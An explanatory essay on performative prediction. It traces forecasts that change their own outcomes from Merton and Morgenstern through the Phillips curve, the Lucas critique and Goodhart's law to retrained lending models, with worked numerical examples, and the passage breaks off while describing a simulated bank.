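# When an AI's predictions change the behavior they predict inside organizations

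## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

A performative prediction is one that influences the outcome it predicts, usually because someone acts on it. Suppose a manager receives a forecast that one of her projects will probably fail. She moves three engineers off it to avoid wasting their time, and the project fails. Organizations make decisions like this constantly, and more and more of them use software that scores loan applicants, patients, neighborhoods or staff. They want these forecasts so they can act on them, and their actions can change the outcomes.

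The manager's forecast is a *self-fulfilling prediction* if her use of it made failure more likely. If she had instead sent the project three extra engineers and they had rescued it, the same forecast would have been a *self-defeating prediction*, one whose use makes the predicted outcome less likely. Which label applies therefore depends on how someone uses the forecast as well as on the forecast itself. Some forecasts don't affect what they predict. A rain forecast, for example, leads people to carry umbrellas but does not make rain more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, counts weather prediction among the fields where feedback from forecasts to outcomes is less common.

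The manager cannot tell from the failure alone whether she caused it. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposes a counterfactual test: would the project have succeeded if she had believed it healthy and treated it accordingly? If so, her belief caused the failure; otherwise, it only reflected the facts. Because beliefs that reflect the facts are common, people easily mistake self-fulfilling beliefs for them. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, see the main danger as a loss of scrutiny that might have exposed a self-fulfilling prediction, since a run of true predictions is normally a good reason to trust whoever made them.

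Researchers can test whether a forecast changes what it forecasts by giving people forecasts unrelated to the facts. In a study published in 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave the children of one elementary school an intelligence test, told the teachers that it predicted intellectual "blooming", and named about a fifth of the children, chosen at random, as likely to bloom. Eight months later those children had gained significantly more IQ points than the others, and the only difference between the two groups had been the teachers' expectations. Biggs suspects that teachers in later repeats recognized the deception, since the press had reported the first study widely, and he treats such experiments as setting a lower bound on the effect of belief. But a weak result in a repeat could also mean that the effect is weak.

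### Morgenstern and Merton

Economists were arguing about this a century ago. Oskar Morgenstern, an Austrian who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, spent part of the 1920s at Harvard, where the Harvard Economic Service forecast the business cycle from a set of statistical curves. In a 1928 book, he called such forecasting impossible. Leonard, in an extract posted as *It Is “In Principle” Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020), notes that Morgenstern made several arguments against it, sometimes contradicting himself, and that one was that economic samples were too small and too mixed for statistical induction.

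Morgenstern's more lasting complaint was that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in translation in Friedman's *Fortune Tellers*, 2014). If a trusted service forecasts high grain prices for the autumn, merchants buy in the summer, and the autumn rise does not come. Morgenstern compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty. Each man tries to guess the other's next move, and each guess gives the other a reason to change his plan. Morgenstern thought the chain of guesses gets worse with more than two people.

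Twenty years later the American sociologist Robert Merton described and named the opposite case. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) tells a parable about the Last National Bank, a sound institution in 1932. A rumor spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue frightens other depositors, and the bank fails. Merton contrasts this with predictions about Halley's comet, which do not alter its orbit. He required the belief to be false at the outset, and he warned of a "reign of error" in which the prophet cites the outcome as proof that he was right all along. Biggs drops this requirement because often no fact exists at the outset for the belief to contradict. He requires only that a different belief would have led to a different result.

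Merton was more concerned with race than with banks. White trade unions excluded Black workers, saying they were strikebreakers. After the First World War, thousands of the excluded workers, short of other jobs, took work from employers whose regular staff were on strike, and the unions took this as proof. Merton argued that exclusion had led to the strikebreaking, because Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had since admitted Black workers, but he gave no figures. Biggs also questions a related example, the underfunding of Black schools. The belief that Black people were inferior may have been an excuse for hostility, in which case changing the belief would not have changed the funding.

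### Public forecasts that still come true

Merton mentioned self-defeating forecasts only in a footnote, so Morgenstern's objection stood until 1954. That year, Grunberg and Modigliani (in *The Predictability of Social Events*) and Herbert Simon (in a separate paper) argued that a public forecast can be correct even though people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can. They studied market prices, while Simon studied voters who rally to the candidate ahead in the polls, or to the one behind.

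When someone announces a forecast q, the outcome that follows is R(q), where R is the *response function*. The forecast comes true when q = R(q).

Take the manager again, and suppose this time that she adds staff in proportion to the alarm. Without any warning the project has a 60 percent chance of failing, and every ten points of forecast risk bring enough help to remove five:

R(q) = 0.6 − 0.5q

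If an analyst keeps a forecast of 60 percent to himself, it is correct. If he publishes it, the help removes 30 points and the true chance drops to 30 percent, so his forecast is far too high, as Morgenstern expected. But if he publishes 40 percent, the help removes 20 points and the true chance is 40 percent, which matches his forecast. The *feedback strength* here is −0.5, meaning the outcome falls by half a point for each point the prediction rises.

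Such a number exists for any response without jumps. The gap R(q) − q cannot be negative at q = 0, since no probability is below zero, and cannot be positive at q = 1, since no probability exceeds one. In the example it runs from 0.6 down to −0.9. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous quantity that starts at or above zero and ends at or below it must equal zero somewhere, and there the forecast comes true. In *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give the same proof by pointing out that a pencil line drawn from the left side of a square to the right side must touch the diagonal, unless the pencil is lifted or leaves the square. For several linked quantities, the argument needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a many-dimensional counterpart of the intermediate value theorem.

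Organizations often change their response abruptly when a forecast crosses a cutoff. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of school counselors who pay extra attention to students whose predicted probability falls below a fixed threshold. Suppose a manager does nothing when the forecast risk of failure is below 50 percent, but at 50 percent or above sends in a rescue team that cuts the risk from 60 to 20 percent. Every forecast below 50 percent is then too low and every forecast of 50 percent or more is too high, so no single forecast can be accurate.

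Perdomo shows that a forecaster can get around the jump by randomizing. The manager could announce 49.9 percent three quarters of the time and 50 percent the rest. His forecasts would average about 50 percent, and so would the failure rate (three quarters of 60 plus one quarter of 20). Anyone who checked only the averages would find nothing wrong, although the projects marked 49.9 would fail three times as often as those marked 50.

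Even without jumps, the 1954 result does not show that a forecast that comes true is a good one to publish. In the proportional example, 40 percent is the correct forecast, but announcing 100 percent would be better for the project, because it would lower the chance of failure to 10 percent if the manager believed it.

There may also be several forecasts that would each come true if announced. Suppose a forecaster announces that a share q of depositors will withdraw their money, and the share who then do so is R(q) = 3q² − 2q³. Forecasts of 0, 50 and 100 percent would all be correct. A forecast of 30 percent leads to about 22 percent withdrawing, and one of 70 percent to about 78, so beliefs below 50 percent drift toward no withdrawals and beliefs above it drift toward everyone withdrawing. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy has no reason to prefer the outcome with no withdrawals. The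 same problem arises with AI forecasters that can choose among self-consistent forecasts.

Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that to find the correct public forecast, Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole of R, including how far people will believe him. If the manager gives the forecast only half as much weight, so that R(q) = 0.6 − 0.25q, the correct public forecast moves from 40 to 48 percent. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the hard part of social prediction is the private prediction. Palacio-Vera's model supports this conclusion only for groups with enough people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam. Where nearly everyone does what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, the forecaster's difficulty is being believed, because a fully believed public forecast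 can come true even though no correct private forecast was possible.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a further limit in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. Even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo's paper gives the most encouraging answer so far to the problem of search, at least for predictions that affect outcomes but not the facts used to make them. The forecaster does not need to know R. He announces a forecast, sees what happens, and chooses the next forecast so that his past errors cannot accumulate in one direction. At the end, for each new case he draws one rule at random from all those he has used. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times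 as many. A bank with a hundred thousand loans may have enough cases, but a finance ministry that publishes one growth forecast a year does not.

### Three routes from forecast to outcome

A forecast can change behavior only if someone believes it and uses it. King and Mertens observe that people often believe forecasts for reasons unrelated to evidence: the predictor has a reputation, others already rely on the forecast, or office procedure includes one.

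A forecast changes the outcome most directly when the organization acts on it. In the manager's story, she moved the engineers and the project lost people it needed. In Fybish and Susnjak's example, a bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant with a poor score, and the extra cost helps push the borrower into default.

The people a prediction is about may also react to it. If the project's staff hear of the forecast and start applying for other jobs, the project can collapse without any decision by the manager. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that drivers who learn that a road is clear switch to it and fill it up. Some people try to change the prediction itself. A patient who knows that "high-risk" patients get more follow-up care may exaggerate his symptoms to qualify.

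A forecast can also change the record without changing the facts. A review board that expects a project to fail may record a two-week delay as a failure, when it would have forgiven the same delay in another project. King and Mertens describe a teacher who expects a student to do well and so grades the essay generously, even though the student has worked no differently. A multiple-choice test with a fixed key leaves much less room for such generosity. King and Mertens count these cases as self-fulfilling, but Biggs requires that the student actually improve, and he attributes improvement that only the teacher sees to confirmation bias. The wider definition is more useful for an organization that builds its next forecast from its own records, because a distorted record distorts that forecast even if the facts haven't changed.

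### Training, error, calibration and AUC

A predictive model is a rule that turns facts about a case into a forecast. To train one, an analyst collects past cases with known outcomes and has a computer adjust the rule until its error on those cases is as small as possible. The formula for the error is called the *loss*. Under squared loss, a forecast that a project has a 70 percent chance of failing has a loss of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the project fails and 0.7² = 0.49 if it succeeds, and the analyst averages these losses over all the cases. The method assumes that new cases will come from the same source as the old ones, whatever the model predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that machine learning theory had this assumption built in until recently.

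*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated model gives projects a 70 percent chance of failure, 70 percent of them fail. *Discrimination* is how well a model ranks cases that have the outcome above those that do not. Its usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which runs from 0.5 for chance to 1 for a perfect ranking. Suppose two projects with forecasts of 80 and 40 percent failed, and two with forecasts of 60 and 10 percent succeeded. Pairing each failure with each success gives four pairs. The failed project had the higher forecast in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Halving every forecast would change the calibration but not the AUC.

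Performative predictions distort both calibration and AUC. For example, ten projects might each have a 50 percent chance of failure if left alone, while a faulty model gives each an 80 percent chance. The model looks perfectly calibrated if the manager takes staff away from them and eight fail, but badly calibrated if she rescues them and only two fail. In both cases, it overestimated the original risk by thirty points. Similarly, taking staff from the projects ranked most likely to fail tends to raise the AUC, and rescuing them tends to lower it.

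A calibrated forecaster can still have the largest possible error. In Perdomo's proof, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50 percent or lower, and one point below it when the forecast is higher. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50 percent and slightly more is calibrated under any test too coarse to distinguish those two numbers, yet his average squared error is about 0.25, as bad as this setting allows. If he always forecast 0 percent, the event would happen 1 percent of the time and his error would be 0.01. The calibrated forecaster's own forecasts make the event about as unpredictable as a coin toss, and the data he then collects give him no reason to change them, which researchers call performative stability.

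## Economic policy models that failed once governments relied on them

The best-known statistical relationship to break down after governments relied on it is the Phillips curve, which links inflation to unemployment. It began as a study of British wages. Phillips (1958), in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage*, compared unemployment with wage growth from 1861 to 1957 and found that wages rose fastest when few people were out of work. His explanation was that employers who are short of workers outbid each other, while workers resist pay cuts even when jobs are scarce. The curve is therefore steep at low unemployment and almost flat at high unemployment. For the years up to 1913 he fitted this formula, with both quantities in percent:

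wage growth = 9.638 × unemployment^(−1.394) − 0.9

The formula also worked for some later periods. From 1925 to 1929, unemployment averaged 10.94 percent. At that level the formula gives a wage fall of 0.56 percent a year, and wages actually fell by 0.60 percent. Assuming that productivity grew by 2 percent a year, Phillips calculated that unemployment of just under 2.5 percent would keep prices stable. He called his conclusions tentative and made an exception for years when import prices rose sharply.

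Samuelson and Solow (1960) then looked for the same pattern in US data in *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy*. They found "points all over the place", though the postwar years lined up better. They drew a rough curve on which stable prices went with about 5.5 percent unemployment, and 3 percent unemployment went with about 4.5 percent inflation. In the caption, they called the curve a "menu of choice".

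Economists still disagree about how much harm the menu did. Sargent and Söderström (2000), in *The conquest of American inflation*, write that Samuelson and Solow suggested raising inflation to reduce unemployment, and that policymakers soon did so. Forder (2010), in *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips Curve*, disputes the common claim that Samuelson and Solow's paper presented the curve as stable and exploitable. The paper itself mostly supports Forder. On the page after the figure, Samuelson and Solow warn that the policies of the next few years might shift the curve, partly by changing what people expect. They also predict that politics will put the country somewhere between the two points, but they recommend neither point.

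In the late 1960s Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps explained why the curve would shift. Workers care about what their wages will buy, so if they expect 5 percent inflation they ask for 5 percent more. Inflation then lowers unemployment only when it is higher than people expected. A simple version is:

inflation = expected inflation − (unemployment − 6)

Suppose the *natural rate*, the level of unemployment when inflation matches expectations, is 6 percent. People expect 2 percent inflation, and the government wants 3 percent unemployment. It can get this for one year with 5 percent inflation. If people then expect each year's inflation to match the last, keeping unemployment at 3 percent takes 8 percent inflation the next year and 11 percent the year after. Friedman guessed that the initial gains from higher inflation would last two to five years, and that full adjustment would take a couple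 of decades.

Charts in the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Milton Friedman* (2022) show the US years of the 1960s lying close to a single downward curve, and the years from 1970 to 2015 scattered far from it. In 1975 US unemployment averaged about 8.5 percent while consumer prices rose by about 9 percent, a combination well off the 1960 menu. The short-run trade-off survived, however. When the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) under Paul Volcker forced inflation down, it fell from 15 to 2.5 percent between 1979 and 1983 while unemployment rose from 5 to 11 percent, according to rough figures in Economics Help's *Which view of Phillips Curve is correct?*

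### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas extended the objection from one curve to a whole way of giving advice. Government economists used large models made of equations for consumption, investment, wages and prices, all fitted to past data. To compare two policies, they put each one into the model, left the equations alone and compared the results. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that such comparisons were worthless. His argument runs as follows:

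1. The equations describe decisions, such as how much households spend and how much firms invest.
2. People make these decisions by looking ahead, so what is best for them depends on how they expect prices, taxes and incomes to behave.
3. A new policy rule changes how prices, taxes and incomes behave.
4. A new policy rule therefore changes the equations.

The fourth point follows from the third only if people notice the new rule, as Lucas accepted. He wrote that if a government changes course without announcing any pattern, people find out gradually and nobody can predict how they will respond.

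The equation for inflation above is enough to show the effect. Suppose the government's rule is to aim for 2 percent inflation every year, which it misses by small amounts that nobody can foresee. People expect 2 percent, so the data follow

inflation = 8 − unemployment

An analyst who fits a line to these data will find exactly this, and will advise that 5 percent inflation would bring unemployment down to 3 percent. The government takes the advice and aims for 5 percent. People who know the rule now expect 5 percent, and the data follow

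inflation = 11 − unemployment

At 5 percent inflation, unemployment is 6 percent, the same as before. The slope is the same, but the constant has risen from 8 to 11 because expectations followed the rule.

Other coefficients can change too. Suppose the government still wants inflation to average 5 percent but now lets past misses fade slowly, by aiming each year for 1 percent plus 0.8 times last year's inflation. People expect that amount, so a new fit gives

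inflation = 7 + 0.8 × last year's inflation − unemployment

The coefficient on last year's inflation has gone from zero to 0.8, although workers and firms have the same wants and abilities as before. An analyst who worked out the long run by assuming constant inflation would conclude that the country could hold unemployment at 5 percent forever by accepting 10 percent inflation, when no steady rate of inflation would keep it there. Economists did reason this way. Sargent and Söderström recount that Robert Solow and James Tobin proposed a test in 1968 that took coefficients on past inflation adding up to less than one as evidence of a lasting trade-off.

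In Lucas's own model even the slope depends on policy. A seller who sees the price of his product rise cannot tell whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising. He responds by producing more, but the size of his response depends on

variance of relative prices ÷ (variance of relative prices + variance of surprise inflation)

If the two variances are equal, this fraction is one half. If the variance of surprise inflation then triples, it falls to a quarter. A government that surprises people more often therefore gets less extra output from each surprise.

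Lucas also estimated how large such errors could be. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had calculated how much equipment firms would buy in response to a tax credit, assuming that firms regarded any credit as permanent. But a government fighting a recession wants firms to see the credit as temporary, so they hurry to buy before it ends. For a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as the Hall-Jorgenson method would give. He cautioned that this figure depended on his assumption that firms adjust within a year, and would probably be somewhat smaller with realistic delays.

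Other economists had made this argument before Lucas. Ragnar Frisch of Norway presented it in 1938, and Trygve Haavelmo, also Norwegian, illustrated it in 1944 with the example of a car. Tests on a flat, dry road would establish a precise relationship between throttle pressure and top speed, but that relationship could fail as soon as any working part of the car changed. Lucas credited several predecessors, including Frank Knight and John Muth.

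Lucas praised the models' short-term forecasts. Forecasters refitted their equations often and corrected the constants by the size of their recent errors. But he argued that a good record of forecasting the next few quarters is no evidence that a model can compare policies. In the example above, the analyst's advice is wrong even though his line fits the past perfectly.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, made a similar remark at a conference in Sydney in 1975. He joked that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Central banks had estimated how the quantity of money moved with interest rates and incomes, and some had begun to set targets for particular measures of money. In his recollection *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he says that some weakening of these relationships was to be expected after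 the oil shock and the property boom and bust of the early 1970s, but he was struck that the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the measures chosen as targets.

The joke became known as Goodhart's law, which differs from the Lucas critique, though people often treat them as the same idea. Goodhart's law is about a measure that becomes unreliable when policymakers try to control it. If a central bank limits one kind of bank deposit, for example, banks and their customers can move money into another kind that it does not count. The official figure falls while people borrow and spend as before, so it no longer measures what the central bank cares about. The Phillips curve could fail without anyone manipulating the inflation or unemployment figures, because workers and employers behaved differently when they expected a different policy. A central bank in Goodhart's situation can look for a better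 measure of money, but even a perfect measure of unemployment would not have made the 1960 menu reliable.

The way officials chose their targets could also explain Goodhart's observation. They presumably picked measures that had fitted past data well, and the best-fitting of several measures is likely to fit less well later even if nobody uses it as a target.

### A government that keeps refitting the wrong model

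Lucas treated policy changes as coming from outside the model, but Thomas Sargent wanted to explain them too. In his book *The Conquest of American Inflation* (1999), which he summarizes with Söderström, the government is unaware of the Lucas critique. Every period, it fits its Phillips curve to the latest data, chooses the inflation rate that looks best on that curve, and so produces the data for the next fit.

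If the government weights all past data equally, this process typically settles into a *self-confirming equilibrium*. The government's model may be wrong, but it is the best fit to the data that the government's policy produces, so refitting leaves it unchanged. Machine learning researchers would call the model performatively stable.

QuantEcon's *Self-Confirming Equilibria*, a lecture from an online course in economics, works through an example from the book. The natural rate is 5 percent, and each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by one point. The government dislikes both inflation and unemployment and tries to minimize the sum of their squares. It believes that

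unemployment = 10 − inflation

The best choice on this line is 5 percent inflation and 5 percent unemployment, so the government aims for 5 percent inflation, and the public comes to expect it. Actual inflation still misses the target slightly. When it is 5.3 percent, the surprise lowers unemployment to 4.7 percent on average, as the government's line predicts.

The government wrongly believes that ending inflation, which it never tries, would raise unemployment to 10 percent. Unemployment would actually return to 5 percent once people expected no inflation. The government can't learn this from its data because they include only small, unexpected departures from 5 percent inflation, and its model predicts the effects of those correctly. More years of the same policy would only make the government more confident in its wrong estimate of how inflation affects unemployment.

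The outcome also depends on which variable the analysts predict. If they predict inflation from unemployment and then solve the equation for unemployment, instead of predicting unemployment directly from inflation, random shocks to unemployment distort the slope. They conclude that each point of inflation lowers unemployment by two points. The government then aims for 10 percent inflation, and unemployment is still 5 percent. If the analysts had only been describing the economy, this choice would have affected only their estimates.

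A government can escape the trap by giving recent data more weight, as it might if it suspects that the economy is changing. A run of chance events can then make the trade-off between inflation and unemployment look worse than usual, so the government lowers inflation a little. Expectations follow, unemployment hardly rises, and the new data make the trade-off look worse still. In a simulation of 1,000 periods that Sargent and Söderström report, inflation starts near 5 percent, drops almost to zero, stays there for a long time and then drifts back up, and the cycle repeats. They note the irony that procedures that ignore the Lucas critique do better in this model than those that respect it.

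Sargent, Williams and Zha later estimated a model of this kind on US data. They concluded that shocks in the 1970s misled the Federal Reserve about the trade-off, and that by the early 1980s its updated beliefs could explain Volcker's disinflation. But other accounts also fit the period. According to Sargent, Christina and David Romer hold that the Federal Reserve had accepted the natural rate theory by 1970 but misjudged the natural rate. *Why Inflation Rose and Fell*, by Giorgio Primiceri, combines the two approaches. In his estimated model, long bouts of high inflation can occur when policymakers underestimate both the natural rate and the persistence of inflation.

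Sargent and Noah Williams returned to the subject in 2025 to ask why the Federal Reserve was slow to raise interest rates when inflation surged in 2021. They suggest that its earlier success had misled it. When a central bank reacts promptly to inflation, the data show inflation fading quickly and barely responding to the state of the economy. If the bank overlooks its own role in producing these patterns, it will expect the next surge to fade by itself. QuantEcon's *The Lost Conquest* reproduces part of this work with a simulated central bank that refits its model every quarter. Had the simulated bank kept its estimates from 2000, it would have raised its rate well above 4 percent before the Federal Reserve began raising its own.

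With updated beliefs, its recommendations have a correlation of 0.95 with actual interest rates since 1991. This is weaker support than it suggests, because each quarter's calculation starts from the previous quarter's actual rate and penalizes large changes, which keeps the two series close. Sargent and Williams also acknowledge that government spending and debt may instead have been the cause.

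### Evidence for the critique, and the proposed remedy

Phillips's own data don't fit easily with a strict reading of Lucas. Between 1861 and 1957, Britain left the gold standard, fought two world wars and adopted high employment as a policy goal. Yet the curve Phillips fitted to the years before 1914 almost exactly matched 1950 and the years from 1953 to 1957, once he allowed wages seven months to respond. An estimated relationship can evidently survive big changes in policy. This one did so perhaps because people had not yet come to expect lasting inflation.

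Statistical tests often found that models stayed stable across policy changes, too. In 1995 Neil Ericsson and John Irons surveyed the papers that cited Lucas and found virtually no evidence that his critique mattered in practice. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer reported in 2003 that some models with forward-looking expectations were less stable across changes in US monetary policy than models based on past inflation. But Jesper Lindé showed in 2001 that the usual test often fails to detect the problem in samples of realistic length, even in simulated economies where the critique holds by construction.

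Some of the disagreement may come from looking at different coefficients. In 2022, Jonathon Hazell and colleagues used data on US states to estimate that the slope of the Phillips curve was already small in the early 1980s. They attributed most of the fall in inflation under Volcker to lower long-run expectations. In the simple model above, the constant moved a lot and the slope only a little, as Friedman and Phelps would have predicted.

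Ordinary people may also not follow policy closely. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2025) argue in *Inflation, Expectations and Monetary Policy* that inflation expectations are not anchored to central banks' targets, and that new policy frameworks are unlikely to change this. If so, people's expectations may respond little to the announcement of a new rule and much more to living through high inflation. The critique would then apply with a delay, and a model fitted to past data could remain useful for a while after the rule changed.

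Lucas's remedy was to model the decisions themselves. Economists try to estimate what people want and what technology allows, which they assume policy does not change, and then calculate what people would do under each policy rule. In his tax example, the cost of capital and the rate at which machines wear out stay the same, and the model gives a different response for each pattern of credits. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* was an early compromise that kept two existing models, one of them from the St. Louis Federal Reserve, but let expectations respond to the policy being simulated. Models built from preferences and technology later became standard at central banks, and researchers who test policies on simulated populations must also decide what to hold fixed.

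The supposedly fixed parameters can also shift, as Lucas conceded for technology. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez found in 2007 that the parameters governing how often firms change their prices, which many structural models treat as constant, moved with inflation. Firms have more reason to revise their prices when inflation is high, so a modeler who fixes the frequency repeats the mistake Lucas described.

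Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon raised a more basic objection, that the remedy is itself open to the critique. Grossman takes up this objection in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*. An economist who compares two permanent rules assumes that people living under the first never considered that the government might switch to the second. If they had, they would have acted on that possibility, and the data from the first rule would reflect it. Grossman proposes modeling the government's choices along with everyone else's. That may improve forecasts, but it leaves an adviser little to recommend, because the model already predicts what the government will do.

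## A lender that retrains on borrowers its own scores have affected

A bank trains a default model on past loans, uses the forecasts to set interest rates, and keeps retraining the model on the loans it made at those rates. Sargent's government did much the same when it refitted its Phillips curve every period to data that its own policy had produced. Retraining is the usual fix for a model that has lost accuracy because the world has changed, but here the bank's use of the model causes some of the change.

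When a lender predicts a high risk of default, it charges a higher interest rate, which can itself push the borrower into default. Applicants also react to the model. Someone who learns that open credit lines raise his predicted risk may close a few before applying, which lowers the prediction without making him better able to repay.

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, suggest that a bank might deal with the interest-rate problem by predicting whether a borrower would default at a given rate. This requires records of similar borrowers who paid different rates. If a single model has set every rate, borrowers with the same finances have all paid the same one, and the bank cannot separate the effect of the rate from the effect of the finances. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider gaming by applicants harder to fix, because it breaks the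 correlations the model learned from older loans.

### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) put the problem in mathematical form in *Performative Prediction*. They start from the *distribution map*, the rule that gives the data an organization will see after deploying each possible model. Here θ stands for the numbers that define a model, such as the weight it puts on income, and D(θ) stands for the applicants and repayments that follow from using it. The bank sees D(θ) only for the models it has used. The theory assumes that the map stays fixed, so the same model would produce the same data in any year.

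The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

The model with the lowest performative risk is *performatively optimal*. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a smaller loss on the data from D(θ), so retraining leaves it unchanged. A stable model is the counterpart of the public forecast that comes true in the 1954 papers, except that it makes a separate forecast for each borrower. A bank can test for stability by refitting its model to its latest data and checking whether the fit improves. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that it has no such test for optimality, because its data generally do not show how borrowers would have behaved under a different model.

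Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Their example translates easily into lending. Suppose a bank has risky applicants, 70 percent of whom default if the bank treats everyone alike, and safe applicants, 30 percent of whom do. (Real default rates are much lower, but these keep the arithmetic simple.) Each point by which a forecast exceeds 50 percent adds 0.2 points to the applicant's true chance of default, and each point by which it falls short takes 0.2 points off. The model has one adjustable number, θ, and forecasts 0.5 + θ for risky applicants and 0.5 − θ for safe ones. For a risky applicant,

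true chance of default = 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2θ

The first 0.2 is the base signal, the difference that exists whatever the bank forecasts. The second is the feedback strength.

An analyst who trains the model on old loans, made before the bank used forecasts, gets θ = 0.20 and forecasts 70 percent for risky applicants. Once the bank acts on this, 74 percent of them default. Retraining moves θ to 0.24, then to 0.248, and eventually to 0.25, where the forecast is 75 percent and 75 percent default. But the stable model is not the most accurate one. The average squared error of a model in use works out as

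PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ²

which is smallest at θ = 0.33.

| Model | θ | Forecast for risky applicants | Share who default | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old loans | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model forecasts an 83 percent default rate for a group in which 77 percent default. It still has the smallest error because its exaggerated forecast moves the true default rate further from 50 percent, which makes outcomes easier to predict. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast has some error when the outcome is uncertain, and this unavoidable error shrinks as the true chance moves away from 50 percent. Moving from the stable to the optimal model cuts the unavoidable error by about 0.009, while the exaggeration adds only about 0.004. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the gain from changing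 outcomes *steering*, as opposed to learning. Retraining would undo this gain, because the forecast that best fits a group in which 77 percent default is 77 percent.

The three models rank differently for borrowers, because the most accurate is the one under which most risky applicants default. Feedback also makes the results of the bank's quality checks look better, as it did for the manager who took staff off her projects. The first model's error fell from 0.21 on the old loans to 0.194 in use, although nobody had improved the model.

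### When retraining settles down

In the lending example, each round of retraining removes four fifths of the remaining distance to the stable model. The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a general condition for this kind of convergence, in terms of three quantities:

sensitivity × smoothness ÷ strong convexity < 1

*Sensitivity* (ε) is how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. The distance between two datasets is the smallest average distance the points of one must move to turn it into the other. *Smoothness* (β) is how fast the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves. *Strong convexity* (γ) is the least curvature of the loss. If the loss is pictured as a bowl with the best-fitting model at the bottom, a small change in the data hardly moves the bottom when the bowl is sharply curved. In the lending example, β and γ are both 2, so they cancel out and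 leave the feedback strength of 0.2.

The proof compares two versions of the model that are a distance d apart. The bank retrains each version on the data that version produces. The two datasets are at most εd apart, so the slopes of the two bowls differ by at most βεd at any point. The second retrained model lies at the bottom of its own bowl, where the slope is zero, so the slope of the first bowl at that point is at most βεd. The first retrained model lies at the bottom of the first bowl. Because that bowl has a curvature of at least γ, its slope at a distance r from the bottom is at least γr. The two retrained models are therefore at most εβd/γ apart.

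If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two versions of the model closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one stable model, which retraining approaches from any starting point. If the ratio is 0.5, ten rounds remove at least 99.9 percent of the starting model's distance from the stable one.

Retraining can fail if any of the assumptions doesn't hold. Suppose the bank forecasts the same probability of default for all its borrowers. If the forecast is at least 0.5, the bank assigns each of them a financial adviser and nobody defaults. If it is lower, the bank does nothing and everybody defaults. After a forecast of 1, the data contain no defaults, so retraining gives 0. After a forecast of 0, everybody has defaulted, so retraining gives 1. The forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever, each with a squared error of 1, the largest possible. The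 optimal model always forecasts 0.5 and has a squared error of 0.25.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that jumps of this kind make convergence hard to prove. Banks create them when they approve every applicant whose forecast risk is below a cutoff. The problem should be milder for a bank with many varied applicants, because a small change to the model moves only a few of them across the cutoff, whereas in the alternating example all of them cross at once.

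Curvature in the loss matters as much as the absence of jumps. Perdomo and colleagues give an example of a loss without curvature, where retraining swings between two extreme models however weak the feedback is. Analysts can add curvature by penalizing large weights.

The theorem also assumes that the bank sees all the data its model would produce, but the bank actually sees a finite number of loans. Under the 2020 paper's guarantee for finite samples, a bank that records ten facts and one outcome for each borrower needs 2¹¹, or about 2,000, times as many loans to halve the permitted distance from the stable model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a more practical result, also from 2020, for a bank that adjusts its model slightly after every loan. The model's expected squared distance from the stable model shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of loans. Deploying each adjustment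 immediately works well when feedback is weak, but when feedback is strong, the bank does better to gather more loans between deployments.

Time may be a bigger obstacle than the number of loans. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that applicants may take years to learn how best to respond to a model, and that a bank may wait years to see who defaults. If each round takes three years and the ratio is 0.5, the bank needs four rounds, or twelve years, to remove nine tenths of the distance. By then the economy will have changed, and so will the distribution map.

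### Simulated borrowers

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated bank. They selected records for 18,357 people, about 45 percent of whom had defaulted, from a credit dataset published by Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. The bank used ten facts about each person to predict default with logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum of facts into a probability.

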